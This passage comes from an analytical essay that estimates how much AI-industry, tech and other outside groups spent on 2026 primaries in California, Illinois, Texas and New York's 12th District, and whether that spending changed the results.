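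|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | Ada Briceño | Third | 1,995 short | Not on the ballot |
| 68 | Jessie Lopez | Second | 1,457 ahead | Won by 5,288 votes |
| 12 | Jackie Elward | Second | 5,090 ahead | Won by 26,112 votes |

**District 68** includes Santa Ana. Lopez finished second in June, although some accounts say she lost. She received 22,504 votes, behind fellow city councilmember David Penaloza with 23,305 and ahead of Mayra Ruiz, a Republican, with 21,047. In all, 71,613 people voted.

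If Lopez had lost 1,458 votes to candidates other than Ruiz, Penaloza would have faced a Republican in a district Democrats had carried by 22 points. Instead he faced Lopez again, and she won with 52.4 percent of 111,708 votes. Her lead grew as counties processed late ballots, and a week after the election it was just over 4,100 votes (Custodio, 2026, *Santa Ana Councilwoman Jessie Lopez’ Lead Widens in Assembly Race*).

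This race shows how much can depend on second place, but it is little evidence about technology money in particular. *Progressives Widen Leads in Tight Santa Ana Mayoral and State Assembly Races* (Elattar, 2026) describes Penaloza as backed by a police union, and the speaker of the Assembly had also endorsed him.

**District 12**, north of San Francisco, is a clearer defeat for technology donors. According to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*, a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting Eric Lucan, a Marin County supervisor. The super PAC's description fits Grow California. Lucan's opponent was Elward, a labor organizer and Rohnert Park city council member.

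Lucan led the June primary with 28.3 percent to Elward's 22.6, and a Republican took 19.4. In November, Elward beat Lucan by 56.5 percent to 43.5. Together, the two candidates received about 118,000 more votes than in June, and Elward got 65 percent of the increase.

This result is surprising because the district's Republicans no longer had a candidate, and one might have expected them to prefer the more moderate Democrat. McCormick (2026) predicted in *How Liberal Is Marin County, Really?* that independent voters would decide the race and noted that the candidates differed sharply on AI regulation and wealth taxes.

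Elward may have won for several reasons. KQED's *In This North Bay Assembly Race, Big Tech and Labor Battle* describes how dozens of volunteers, most of them union members, gathered on a Saturday in October to knock on doors for her. The outgoing assemblymember and the state's largest teachers' union had endorsed her. She also made the spending an issue, telling her volunteers that they would not let a billionaire take over what they had built.

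District 12 voters may also have been harder to sway with ads. About 160,000 people voted there in June, compared with 90,000 in District 67, although California's Assembly districts have similar populations. People who vote in primaries tend to follow politics more closely. But this can't fully explain the progressive victories, since Lopez won in a district with much lower turnout.

The two wins show that a candidate who leads in June can still lose in November to a rival who remains on the ballot. They don't show that Briceño would have beaten Pulido in November. Morales had 5,136 more votes than Pulido in June, so the two Democrats would have faced each other only if the Republican result had also been different.

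### Senate District 10

In Silicon Valley, technology committees and investors spent $3.41 million on Scott Sakakihara, a Union City councilmember, in the primary for Senate District 10. *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (2026), San Jose Inside's version of Wolffe's article, takes the figure from The Truth About Tech Money, a website that opposes such spending. Sakakihara advanced from the primary and won in November. Anne Kepner, a lawyer and consumer advocate, and David Cohen, a San Jose councilmember, lost in the primary.

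An average of about 236,000 people per state Senate district voted in the June primary, so the spending came to roughly $14 per vote cast, about a seventh of the rate in District 67. It helped to elect someone who will have one of 40 votes in the Senate, compared with one of 80 in the Assembly. His term is four years, twice as long as an Assembly member's.

The effect of the money is harder to judge here than in District 67, where there was at least a report of polling from before the spending began. Without similar evidence for Sakakihara, the money could have decided his race or made no difference.

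### Would these candidates have won anyway?

The analysts KQED cites say the technology committees mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts, and the overall results support this. Democrats won 68 of the Assembly's 80 seats, their largest majority ever, and Becerra won the governorship with almost 66 percent of the vote. All 51 Democratic Assembly members who ran for reelection won, and Democrats held all nine seats their departing members left open.

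The November victories over Republicans are therefore almost worthless as evidence that the money worked.

But a safe seat only explains why a Democrat won, not why Pulido won instead of Briceño, which is what the donors were paying for. Their influence has to be judged from contests between Democrats, where the record is more mixed. Pulido and Sakakihara got through their primaries, while Lucan lost to another Democrat in November.

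The candidates the donors chose were also experienced local politicians. Asian Journal's *Mark Pulido wins Assembly seat spanning Los Angeles and Orange counties* (2026) notes that Pulido had twice been mayor of Cerritos. The state's attorney general and a former Assembly speaker had endorsed him. Lucan was a county supervisor, and Perea and Sakakihara were city councilmembers. These candidates would have had some chance of winning without the donors' support.

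But their opponents were experienced too. Cohen and Elward sat on city councils, and Briceño had the state party's support. A candidate's local record probably helps explain why donors chose him, but it explains less well why he beat someone with a similar record.

The committees did badly when they worked against the national mood. California Leads also supported several Republicans, including state senator Tony Strickland, Assembly member Greg Wallis and Senate candidate Ed Musgrove, all three of whom lost. Democrats unseated seven Republican Assembly members, including Wallis, whose district the Democratic presidential candidate had carried by 4 points. These losses fit the experimental evidence on general elections.

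The comparison with Mahan is limited because he was one candidate, while the committees spread their money over many races and could avoid those that looked hopeless. A different technology-backed candidate for governor, with a better-known name or fewer strong rivals, might have done much better, so Mahan's loss alone can't establish that $50 million is too little to win a governor's race. Such races look so expensive because they require far more votes. Mahan received about 16 times as many votes as Pulido did in June, but only Pulido advanced.

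Besides wanting lighter AI regulation, Larsen and other wealthy donors had an obvious interest in how legislators would treat taxes on billionaires. One such tax, Proposition 40, was on the November ballot and trailing in early returns (Hessel, 2026, *Elward leads Assembly race; billionaire tax trails statewide*).

In District 67, Airbnb competes with the hotels whose workers Briceño's union represents, so it would have had reason to oppose her even if AI did not exist. The $9.2 million is therefore what several businesses together spent on one seat, each for its own reasons. A company interested only in an AI bill would probably not have spent that much alone, but it might not need to if it can find allies who oppose the same candidate for other reasons.

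### Is $9 million still cheap?

At $9.2 million, an Assembly primary is extremely expensive per vote, but donors care about what they get for the total, and that total is small for companies as large as Meta and Google. If Pulido serves the maximum of twelve years, the spending works out to about $767,000 a year, shared among several donors.

That calculation leaves out the failures. Reported spending in Districts 67 and 12 and Senate District 10 totaled about $16.6 million, and two of the candidates it supported won. That is about $8.3 million per win if both wins depended on the money, and $16.6 million if only one did.

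A legislator is also worth much less than a governor, who can veto any bill. Mahan's $34 million would have paid for 3.7 contests at District 67's price of $9.2 million. A donor might value a friendly governor as much as 20 friendly Assembly members and believe that $9.2 million is certain to turn a loss in an Assembly race into a win. For that donor, spending $34 million on the governor's race is better only if it raises the candidate's chance of winning by more than about 18 percentage points.

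If $9.2 million raises an Assembly candidate's chance of winning by only 50 percentage points, spending on the governor's race would have to raise a candidate's chance by 9 points to be competitive with it. Even that gain looks unlikely in a crowded field for a candidate who ends up at 4 percent. But it could be realistic in a close November race between two candidates for governor, so legislative seats are not always the better use of money.

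I would therefore call the District 67 seat affordable but not cheap. The donors spent far less on other legislative seats, and they spent so much on this one partly because they were trying to stop a strong candidate who was already ahead.

### When the other side answers

Briceño's supporters spent little in response. Outside groups spent about $18 against her for every $1 that the cardrooms spent for her. The seat would have cost more if unions or other allies had also spent money to support her, and how much more depends on how the effects of opposing ads combine.

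Suppose that only the difference between the two sides' spending matters, as in the television studies, and that a dollar has the same effect for either side. Pulido's outside supporters had a spending advantage of $8.7 million. If the other side adds a fixed amount for each dollar the supporters spend, the supporters must spend $8.7 million divided by one minus that amount to keep the same advantage.

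| Response to each attacking dollar | Attackers must spend | Defenders spend |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents (about what happened) | $9.2 million | $0.5 million |
| 25 cents | $11.6 million | $2.9 million |
| 50 cents | $17.4 million | $8.7 million |
| 75 cents | $34.8 million | $26.1 million |
| 90 cents | $87.0 million | $78.3 million |

If the defenders spend 50 cents for every dollar the attackers spend, the attackers must spend nearly twice as much to keep the same advantage. At 75 cents, one Assembly primary costs the attackers as much as the lower estimate for Mahan's whole effort. If the defenders match every dollar, the attackers can't keep their advantage no matter how much they spend.

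The attackers may not need an $8.7 million advantage. Pulido's margin was small, but much of the spending was probably redundant, so a smaller advertising lead might have produced the same result. The table shows how quickly the cost of a given advantage rises when the other side responds, but it doesn't show the least spending with which Pulido could have won.

Voters may instead respond to each side's share of the messages they receive. The attackers supplied about 95 percent of the outside money in District 67. If Briceño's allies had spent $3 million, that share would have fallen to 75 percent, and the attackers would have needed about $55 million to restore it. If so, defenders can greatly weaken an attack while spending far less than the attackers.

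The second assumption seems more realistic once voters have received dozens of ads, because the heavier spender faces diminishing returns while voters may still learn something new from the other side's first few mailings. Briceño needed to win back only 998 of Pulido's voters, which would have cost about $2 million even at $2,000 per switched vote, far above the experimental estimates. The attackers could have responded by spending more, but they were already spending so much that extra money probably did little.

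Defenders can also respond in ways that cost less than advertising. Elward's volunteers talked with voters at their doors, which has had larger effects than mail in experiments during primaries. Spending totals don't include the volunteers' time, so they understate what her side put into the race.

Another inexpensive response is to make the donors the issue. An ad by the group Tech Equity Action, which San Jose Inside used to illustrate Wolffe's article, put Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Jeff Bezos on a mock Mount Rushmore. KQED reports that outside money became a focal point in some races, including District 12. But Wolffe found that the wider backlash against billionaires did not carry over to most legislative contests, despite critics' efforts to draw attention to the spending. The message probably needs a well-organized candidate to deliver it.

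Across the state, there is little sign that other groups spent more in response to the new committees. The new committees spent $41 million, or 30 percent of outside spending on legislative races, which implies a total of about $137 million. Other groups therefore spent about $96 million, slightly less than the nearly $100 million that all groups spent in 2024. Unions may still have moved money from quieter races into the contested ones.

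This could change in 2028. A California Leads strategist told Wolffe that "we aren't taking our foot off the gas for 2028", so unions and other opponents now have two years' warning, compared with less than eight weeks in District 67. If they raise money in advance and commit it early, the committees will have to spend more on each seat or contest fewer seats.

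## Illinois and Texas in 2026: small sums spread over several statehouse primaries

The California committees spent millions of dollars on single seats. People who call state legislators cheap to influence usually mean smaller sums, perhaps $20,000 or $200,000. Meta spent sums of that size in the Illinois and Texas primaries of March 2026. Three of the four candidates it backed for the Illinois House lost, and all three it backed for the Texas Senate won. Its money probably decided few of these races, if any.

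### Meta's four Illinois candidates

Meta's Illinois committee, Making Our Tomorrow, became active five weeks before the March 17 primary. Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow* page, which uses state filings, lists one contribution of $750,000 and $561,032 in spending by March 9. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* puts the spending at about $750,000, which may be right, since the committee had eight more days before the primary to spend the rest.

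The committee backed four Democrats in heavily Democratic districts in and around Chicago, where the primary winner could expect to win in November. Three of the seats were open, and Jaime Andrade was the incumbent in the fourth.

| District and candidate | Meta's spending | Candidate's total funds | Main opponent's funds | Votes, candidate to main opponent | Voters who would have had to switch to reverse the result |
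|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th, Paul Kendrick | $230,000 | not given | not given | 8,719 to 4,360 | 12% |
| 13th, Adam Braun | $172,000 | $1.2 million | $161,000 | 2,915 to 11,367 | 16% |
| 34th, Aja Kearney | $96,000 | $752,000 | $108,000 | 6,588 to 9,420 | 9% |
| 40th, Jaime Andrade | about $63,000 | over $2 million | $268,000 | 7,246 to 9,213 | 6% |

The figures for Meta's spending on Kendrick and Braun come from Capitol Fax's *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (2026). *Money can't buy me love*, by the Illinois political columnist Rich Miller (2026), gives the figure for Kearney and the candidates' funds, which combine their own money with outside spending. Subtracting the sums for Kendrick, Braun and Kearney from $561,032 leaves about $63,000 for Andrade, a rough estimate because the figures come from slightly different dates.

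The vote counts for the 12th, 13th and 40th districts come from the Chicago Board of Elections, which still labeled them unofficial on March 31. The count for the 34th, which extends beyond the city, comes from Shaw Local (2026).

The three losers each had roughly seven or eight times as much money as the person who beat them. Meta supplied only a small part of that money. The sports-betting company DraftKings spent $476,000 on Kearney. DraftKings and Meta together spent $474,000 promoting Braun, and DraftKings spent another $310,000 attacking his rivals. Three outside groups, including Meta's, spent more than $840,000 to help Andrade.

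Outside spending was about $29 per vote cast in Braun's race, $36 in Kearney's and $51 in Andrade's. In California's Senate District 10, the technology-backed candidate advanced with about $14 per vote. The losing Illinois candidates therefore had plenty of money compared with races that other outside groups won.

Braun had been DraftKings' lobbyist at the state capitol, and Miller thinks the poor reputation of lobbyists hurt him. He finished fourth of five, though his funds came to more than $400 per vote he received. The winner, Demi Palecek, was a National Guard member who had declared she would not deploy to assist Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. Most of the money she raised in 2026 came from a committee run by the progressive Democrat David Hogg.

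Kearney had money from the Chicago Teachers Union and from business, but Cleopatra Cowley had a strong field organization. Miller credits Cowley's own work, a state senator's help and an effective ad by INCS Action, a group that supports charter schools and spent $68,000 on her. Cowley is the mother of Hadiya Pendleton, a victim of a 2013 shooting on Chicago's South Side. Many voters may already have known her name, which would have weakened one of the main advantages of advertising in an obscure race.

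**Kendrick**, the one winner, had worked in the Obama White House and on Governor JB Pritzker's campaign, according to The Illinoize's *Legislative Primary Results*. The outgoing legislator, Margaret Croke, had endorsed him, according to Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Illinois Insights Special Edition* (2026). He beat the nearest of his three rivals by 24 points. If Meta's money had the average effect that experiments have found in primaries, 4.5 points, it switched about 830 votes, and he would still have won by about 2,700 without them.

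Opponents in small districts also seem able to reach voters for little money. The three candidates who beat Meta's choices had between $6 and $16 per vote cast. At 70 cents apiece, $6 pays for eight mailings to every person who voted.

### How Andrade lost

Andrade had held his seat since 2013. According to The Illinoize's *Hammond, Andrade Lose Primaries*, House Democrats spent heavily to keep him in it. The Chicago Teachers Union supported his challenger, Miguel Alvelo-Rivera, a progressive who organized for immigrant rights.

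Outside groups both promoted Andrade and attacked his opponent. A super PAC backed by DraftKings spent more than $220,000, according to Cunningham-Cook's *Betting Against Increased Taxes, DraftKings Is Spending Big on Illinois State Races*. By mid-March another committee had spent $346,000, much of it on a message that Alvelo-Rivera had failed to vote in a couple of elections and had criticized the Democratic Party. Meta's estimated $63,000 was therefore a small part of the outside spending.

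Miller attributes the upset to Alvelo-Rivera having enough money to get his message out, many volunteers, and a disciplined campaign. Part of his message was that Andrade was falsely portraying him as pro-ICE. Such an attack is risky against someone known for defending immigrants, because voters who notice the mismatch may stop believing the attacker's other claims. No poll or experiment has measured how many votes the attack moved.

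Andrade would have kept his seat if 984 of Alvelo-Rivera's voters, 6 percent of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. That is more than the average effect of campaign contact in primary experiments. Voters in the 40th District had already seen about $2 million of campaigning for Andrade, so another $63,000 from Meta would very likely have made no difference.

His defeat doesn't show that the $840,000 moved no votes, since he might have lost by 20 points without it instead of 12.

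Other Illinois candidates also lost to opponents with less money. Norine Hammond, the second-ranking Republican in the House, had about $450,000 in backing and lost by 25 points to a challenger who spent around $100,000. In a Democratic primary, appointed incumbent Margaret DeLaRosa had about $83,000 and beat a county board member who had raised $211,000. But Miller's column was about well-funded candidates who lost, so his examples can't show how often that happens.

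### The sports-betting companies' better record

DraftKings and FanDuel, which wanted to stop cities from taxing sports betting, ran a broader campaign than Meta's in the same Illinois primaries through a committee called American Future PAC. IPM Newsroom reports that the committee spent more than $2.5 million on ten legislative races and won seven, while Meta won one of four.

The committee's record was much better than Meta's because its candidates won in races that Meta stayed out of. It also backed three of Meta's four candidates, and all three lost.

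| Type of primary | Races entered by the betting committee | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent with a challenger | 5 | 4 |
| Open seat with more than one candidate | 4 | 2 |
| Only one candidate on the ballot | 1 | 1 |

The unopposed candidate was Fran Hurley, who was running for the state Senate. Chicago's returns list no one else in her Democratic primary, so the money cannot have affected who won. The committee might still have wanted to gain her goodwill or help her in the November election.

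The committee's candidates won two of the four contested open seats, where outside money should be most likely to affect the result. Four races are too few to establish a success rate, but they make the headline figure of 70 percent look much less impressive.

### Meta's Texas slate

In Texas, Meta gave $1.365 million in February to a committee called Forge the Future. The committee spent more than $1.2 million on Republicans before the March 3 primary, according to Brandon Waltens, an editor at the conservative news site Texas Scorecard. Nearly 40 percent went to Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Most of the rest went to three candidates for the state Senate, and eight House incumbents shared about $215,000.

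The next table compares these sums with the number of people who voted in the 2022 Republican primary for governor, divided equally among districts.

| Office | Spending per candidate | Spending per Republican primary voter |
|---|---|---|
| Comptroller, statewide | $495,000 | 25 cents |
| State Senate, three candidates | $152,000–$194,000 | $2.40–$3.10 |
| State House, eight incumbents | $9,000–$38,000 | $0.70–$2.90 |

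Meta spent about as much on Hancock as on the three Senate candidates combined, but roughly ten times as much per voter on each Senate candidate. At the $125 per vote that Sides and colleagues estimated for races for governor, $495,000 would move about 4,000 votes, or 0.2 percent of the votes in a primary of this size. The comptroller's race is therefore nearly useless for judging whether Meta's money worked.

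The Hancock ad was about low taxes and better schools. It did not mention AI or data centers, according to a *Houston Chronicle* report excerpted in The Weaker Party's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). The committee launched its first digital ads eleven days before the primary, which left little time to introduce an unfamiliar candidate.

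All three Senate candidates won, according to the Texas Tribune. Brett Ligon and David Cook, who received about $152,000 and $174,000 from Meta's committee, won by significant margins. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Texas Senate, had endorsed both. His endorsement probably mattered more to Republican primary voters than a short run of Meta ads, and it was also a good sign of who would win.

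Trent Ashby, a state representative from East Texas, had no such endorsement and received $194,000 from the committee. His opponent, Rhonda Ward, received $2 million from one businessman aligned with the Texas secession movement. That is about $32 per Republican primary voter in an average Senate district, compared with about $3 from Meta. Ashby still won. Meta's money may have helped him, but it seems too little to explain his win, especially since he already had supporters and some name recognition as a sitting legislator.

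The next morning, the Texas Tribune named incumbents who had lost, were trailing or were headed for a runoff, and none of the eight House incumbents was among them. Nearly every legislative incumbent in the state was on course to win, so spending an average of $27,000 on each of the eight carried very little risk of backing a loser.

### How established Texas groups fared

Other groups spent much more in the same primaries and knew Texas politics far better than Meta's new committee did, but their results were mixed. Texans for Lawsuit Reform, which wants to make it harder for injury victims to sue, has been a major force in Republican politics for more than 30 years. After faring poorly in the 2025 legislative session, it tried and failed to unseat three Republican House members who had resisted its proposed limits on medical malpractice awards.

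The group also did badly in open seats. It spent millions on Fred Tate, a businessman running in Tarrant County, in the year's most expensive open House primary, but he was on course to lose to Armin Mizani, the mayor of Keller, who had run for the seat before. Even $2 million would be more than $150 per Republican primary voter in an average district. A similar rate, $102 per vote cast, accompanied a narrow success in California's District 67. The group's candidate in a Rio Grande Valley district finished third.

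Casino companies also failed to defeat incumbents they had targeted, including Terri Leo-Wilson and David Lowe, both of whom Governor Greg Abbott supported. The oil billionaire Tim Dunn did somewhat better. A candidate he backed beat incumbent Cecil Bell, and another was leading incumbent Stan Kitzman the morning after the primary, but two other incumbents he opposed appeared to have survived.

Two established groups spent $570,000 defending their ally Angelia Orr, one of two incumbents who survived Dunn's opposition. Texans for Lawsuit Reform spent $424,000 and the casino committee spent $146,000. The total is about $44 per Republican primary voter in an average House district, or 21 times what Meta spent on a typical House incumbent. The casino committee also spent $85,000 on Ken King, the other incumbent who survived.

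These numbers suggest that Meta was not trying to save any House member from defeat, since a legislator facing a serious, well-funded opponent needs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A safe legislator may still appreciate $27,000 in friendly advertising. The spending could therefore have helped Meta build relationships without affecting any election, though election returns cannot show whether it built them.

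The business groups' record is only a rough base rate for AI companies. Texans for Lawsuit Reform chose difficult races against incumbents, while Meta mostly backed incumbents and favored candidates. The difference in their win rates probably comes from which candidates they backed.

### Other states

By August 2026, more than $20 million in AI-industry money had gone to state-level races, according to Tech Oversight Project figures reported by Jenkins. Most of it went to California, Illinois, Texas, Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Ohio and South Dakota. The total includes races for statewide offices, so it overstates spending on legislative races.

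Leading the Future endorsed 18 legislative candidates, who were running in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. The network does not disclose what its issue ads cost, so even if all 18 won, outsiders could not calculate how much it spent per victory.

The network's $800,000 in spending on the Kansas primary for governor is better documented, and its candidate, Ty Masterson, won. But Masterson was already president of the state Senate, and one win in a statewide race doesn't show how much it costs to win a legislative seat.

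Other industries have spent far more on a single district. Bloomberg Government's *DraftKings, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz Flood Cash to State Races* (2026) reports that a group funded by FanDuel and DraftKings spent more than $2.2 million on ads against one candidate for the Alabama Senate, whose district has fewer than 150,000 residents. That was three times what Meta gave its Illinois committee for all four races.

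### Why these races give no rate of return

In the four Illinois House primaries and three Texas Senate primaries, Meta's candidates won four of the seven races. The company spent between $1.08 million and $1.27 million on them, depending on how much of the Illinois gift its committee used. That is roughly $270,000 to $320,000 per win.

But that is not the cost of gaining a seat, because Kendrick, Cook and Ligon would probably have won without Meta's help. If so, Meta spent more than $1 million across these races and could have changed the result only in Ashby's. If Ashby would have won anyway too, Meta gained no seats.

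Meta's win rate also depends on which races are counted. If all eight Texas House incumbents won their primaries, adding them would raise the rate from 57 percent to 80 percent and lower the apparent price per win to about $110,000 to $125,000, even though Meta's money probably decided none of those eight races.

Chance alone could produce very different records. If each of the four Illinois candidates had an even chance, Meta would win one race or none 31 percent of the time. With four wins in seven attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 18 percent to 90 percent. That range is too narrow because it treats the races as independent. The Illinois primaries took place on the same day in neighboring parts of one metropolitan area, and anger at ICE seems to have helped at least two of the winners.

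Meta's return also depends on what the winners do in office. Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, an automated summary on an investment site, lists a social media tax, limits on data center tax breaks and restrictions on algorithms for minors among the bills at stake for Meta. It also reports that several of the candidates Meta supported had publicly favored stricter rules on social media and data centers. Kendrick's victory may therefore help Meta little on some of these bills.

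Waltens expects Texas legislators to return to AI regulation and data centers in the session that begins in 2027. Votes on those bills will show whether the legislators Meta supported take its side, but not whether the money persuaded them, because Meta picked candidates it already considered friendly.

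## Open congressional primaries compared with Senate races

An open US House primary in a safe district has most of the features that should make a state legislative primary sensitive to outside money. There is no incumbent, party labels do not separate the candidates, and the winner can expect to win in November. The main difference is that an average US House district has roughly twelve times as many residents as an average state house district.

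Outside spending is better documented in House races than in the statehouse races in Illinois and Texas. Super PACs must report independent expenditures on federal candidates to the FEC, within a day or two when an election is near, and each report includes the committee's running total for that race.

How much a crowded field lowers the number of votes a candidate needs depends on state law. In Illinois and New York, the candidate with the most votes wins the primary, even without a majority. Micah Lasher won the primary in New York's 12th District in June 2026 with 39 percent. In Texas, the top two candidates go to a runoff unless one gets more than half the vote. Tom Sell, a businessman running in Texas's 19th District, got 40 percent in March 2026, more than double any opponent's share, and still faced a runoff, according to The Texas Tribune.

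### Texas and North Carolina

Leading the Future succeeded in all three Republican House primaries it entered on March 3, spending at least $500,000 on each, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Its Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober in Texas's 10th District and $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann in the 8th. It spent $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Both Texas seats were open because their Republican members were retiring. A Democrat represented the North Carolina district, but redistricting had made it favor Republicans.

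Gober's race is close to the ideal case for an outside group. He was a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, and American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf. Its ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. At $250 per switched vote, the figure implied by the House primary mail experiment discussed earlier, $747,000 would switch about 3,000 votes, or 6 percent of the voters in an average Texas Republican House primary. That is enough to raise a candidate from 47 percent to 53 percent and avoid a runoff.

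The spending may also not have affected the results. Gober and Steinmann each won more than half the vote in a crowded field and avoided a runoff, and candidates who do that usually have a comfortable lead over second place. President Trump had also endorsed Steinmann. The spending on Sell looks even more like backing a likely winner, because American Mission stayed out of the first round and then spent $579,000 in the opening weeks of the runoff, when he was already far ahead.

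Public First, the network that favors stronger AI safeguards, had mixed results that night, but it may have decided one race. It spent about $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina's 4th District. She led by little more than 1,000 votes the next day and kept the nomination. If about 500 of her voters had chosen her opponent, she would have lost. Even if each switched vote cost $2,000, $1.6 million would have switched 800. The AI spending most likely to have changed a result that night therefore supported an incumbent.

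In Texas's 9th District, Public First's Republican arm spent $636,325 supporting Alexandra Mealer and $98,042 opposing Briscoe Cain, a state representative, according to Transformer. Mealer won after a runoff. The Tribune had counted only about $234,000 for her by mid-March, so most of the money probably went into the runoff. Fewer people vote in runoffs, and Mealer had only one opponent.

It isn't clear how much Public First gained on policy. Mealer told the Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and looked forward to turning Trump's AI framework into law. The framework calls for Congress to override state AI laws it describes as unduly burdensome, while Public First wants to preserve the states' authority.

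### Illinois

Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, supported two former members of Congress in the Illinois primaries of March 17. It spent $1.14 million on Melissa Bean in the 8th District and $1.43 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Bean won and Jackson lost.

Bean also had help from cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups, which Common Dreams credits with giving her the edge over the progressive Junaid Ahmed, so Think Big's effect is hard to separate from theirs. Jackson had a famous name, but he had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, and more advertising does little for a candidate when voters already know something damaging about him.

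Public First's AI network probably did not spend $1 million against Jackson, who lost the 2nd District primary. Some reports describe the race as a fight between the two AI networks, and Matt Brown of the Associated Press writes in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (2026) that the network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent about that much against him. But Transformer lists no spending by the PAC for or against Jackson, and its figures are better evidence because they come from federal filings.

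The crypto industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, also spent more than $800,000 in the 2nd District against Robert Peters, whom Matt Brown describes as a progressive state representative and who had supported crypto regulation. That spending benefited the winner, Donna Miller. In the 7th District, Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, another state legislator who had supported regulating AI and crypto. Ford won, even though at least four other groups also spent against him or for his opponents. Heavy spending can therefore fail to decide an open congressional primary in a safe seat, as it did in three of the four Illinois House primaries where Meta spent money that same day.

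### New York's 12th District

The most expensive contest was in Manhattan, where eight Democrats were on the ballot to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Leading the Future spent money attacking Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Other technology donors then spent more than twice as much supporting him.

City & State (2026), citing *Politico*, puts pro-Bores spending at around $18 million, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts it at $19 million. The sum of the committees' reported spending supports the higher figure.

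| Committee | Position | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | $15.03 million |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | At least $1.98 million |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | At least $1.67 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | $285,000 |
| Super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million |

The first two sums are Transformer's totals from federal filings as of December 1. Dream NYC's figure comes from its report to the FEC (2026) for June 10, and it may have spent more in the last two weeks. The figure for You Can Push Back is the amount Transformer showed in early June plus the late purchases listed in Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*. The first three pro-Bores committees spent about $18.7 million, and Guardrails Alliance brings the total to just under $19 million.

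Jobs and Democracy PAC devoted 81 percent of its independent expenditures for the election cycle to Bores. You Can Push Back appears to be the committee that City & State describes as funded by Chris Larsen, one of Grow California's main funders. If so, Larsen helped Bores, who wrote an AI safety bill in New York, while supporting moderate Democrats in California. Dream NYC's largest donor as of March was an Anthropic employee who gave $290,000, according to Transformer. OpenAI employees gave Bores's own campaign $57,500, although OpenAI's president was paying for part of the attack on him.

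Think Big made most of its attack early, spending nearly $2 million by March and $6.46 million by June 9, according to its FEC (2026) filing. Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported about $3 million in early June, then spent roughly $12 million more before the primary on June 23. If about 90,000 people voted, as in the district's hard-fought Democratic primary of 2022, that $12 million came to over $130 per voter in about three weeks. Some of it must have been spent on reaching people who had already seen many ads for Bores.

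Lasher won, Bores finished second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election.

### Did the attack on Bores work?

Bores lost by "a few thousand votes," according to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety legislation. If the gap was 4,000, Bores would have won if 2,001 of Lasher's voters had switched to him. Think Big paid about $4,100 for each of those votes, so far above the experimental estimates of the cost per vote that its ads could easily have moved enough people. Without the attack, and with everything else the same, Bores might well have won.

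But without Leading the Future's attack, other parts of the race would have changed too. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Calvin says Bores was polling in the single digits before the group got involved, and he credits the backlash for the close result. The attack made Bores, an obscure assemblymember, nationally known and gave rival donors a reason to support him. Without it, he would probably have had much less than $19 million behind him and might have finished further back.

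The polling evidence for this is thin. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports a March poll for Public First that had Bores at 20 percent, one point ahead of Lasher. The poll came after $1.95 million in attack ads against Bores. Public First wanted donors and voters to see him as a contender, so it had reason to release a favorable poll. If the figures are roughly right, Bores gained support while the early attack ads ran, but his own campaign and the news coverage could have produced that gain even if the ads were hurting him.

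Bores also had less of a financial advantage than the AI totals suggest. Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher, his former aide, and Think Big's $8.16 million against Bores total $18.2 million, slightly less than the pro-Bores side spent. Gothamist, using federal records, puts all outside spending in the race at more than $39 million, so these groups account for nearly all of it. Lasher also had Nadler's backing, Governor Kathy Hochul was beside him on election night, and Rogelberg reports that he was expected to win. Those advantages could explain his victory even if neither AI network had much effect.

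In California's District 67, the cardrooms spent about 5 cents in response to each dollar spent on attacks. Bores's supporters spent about $2.30 for each dollar Think Big spent, and he still lost. A large response can keep an attacked candidate competitive but can't guarantee a win, especially when another group is spending heavily on a different candidate.

Leading the Future's $8 million attack failed if its purpose was to replace a vote for AI regulation with a vote against it. Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he said of both networks, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you."

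Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that spending like this is partly a signal to other politicians. The result makes that signal ambiguous, because a politician might conclude that opposing the industry brings either an $8 million attack or $19 million in support. Leading the Future did not celebrate the defeat when Axios asked about it, which Calvin took as an admission that it wasn't responsible. But it could equally have held back because the winner agreed with Bores on AI.

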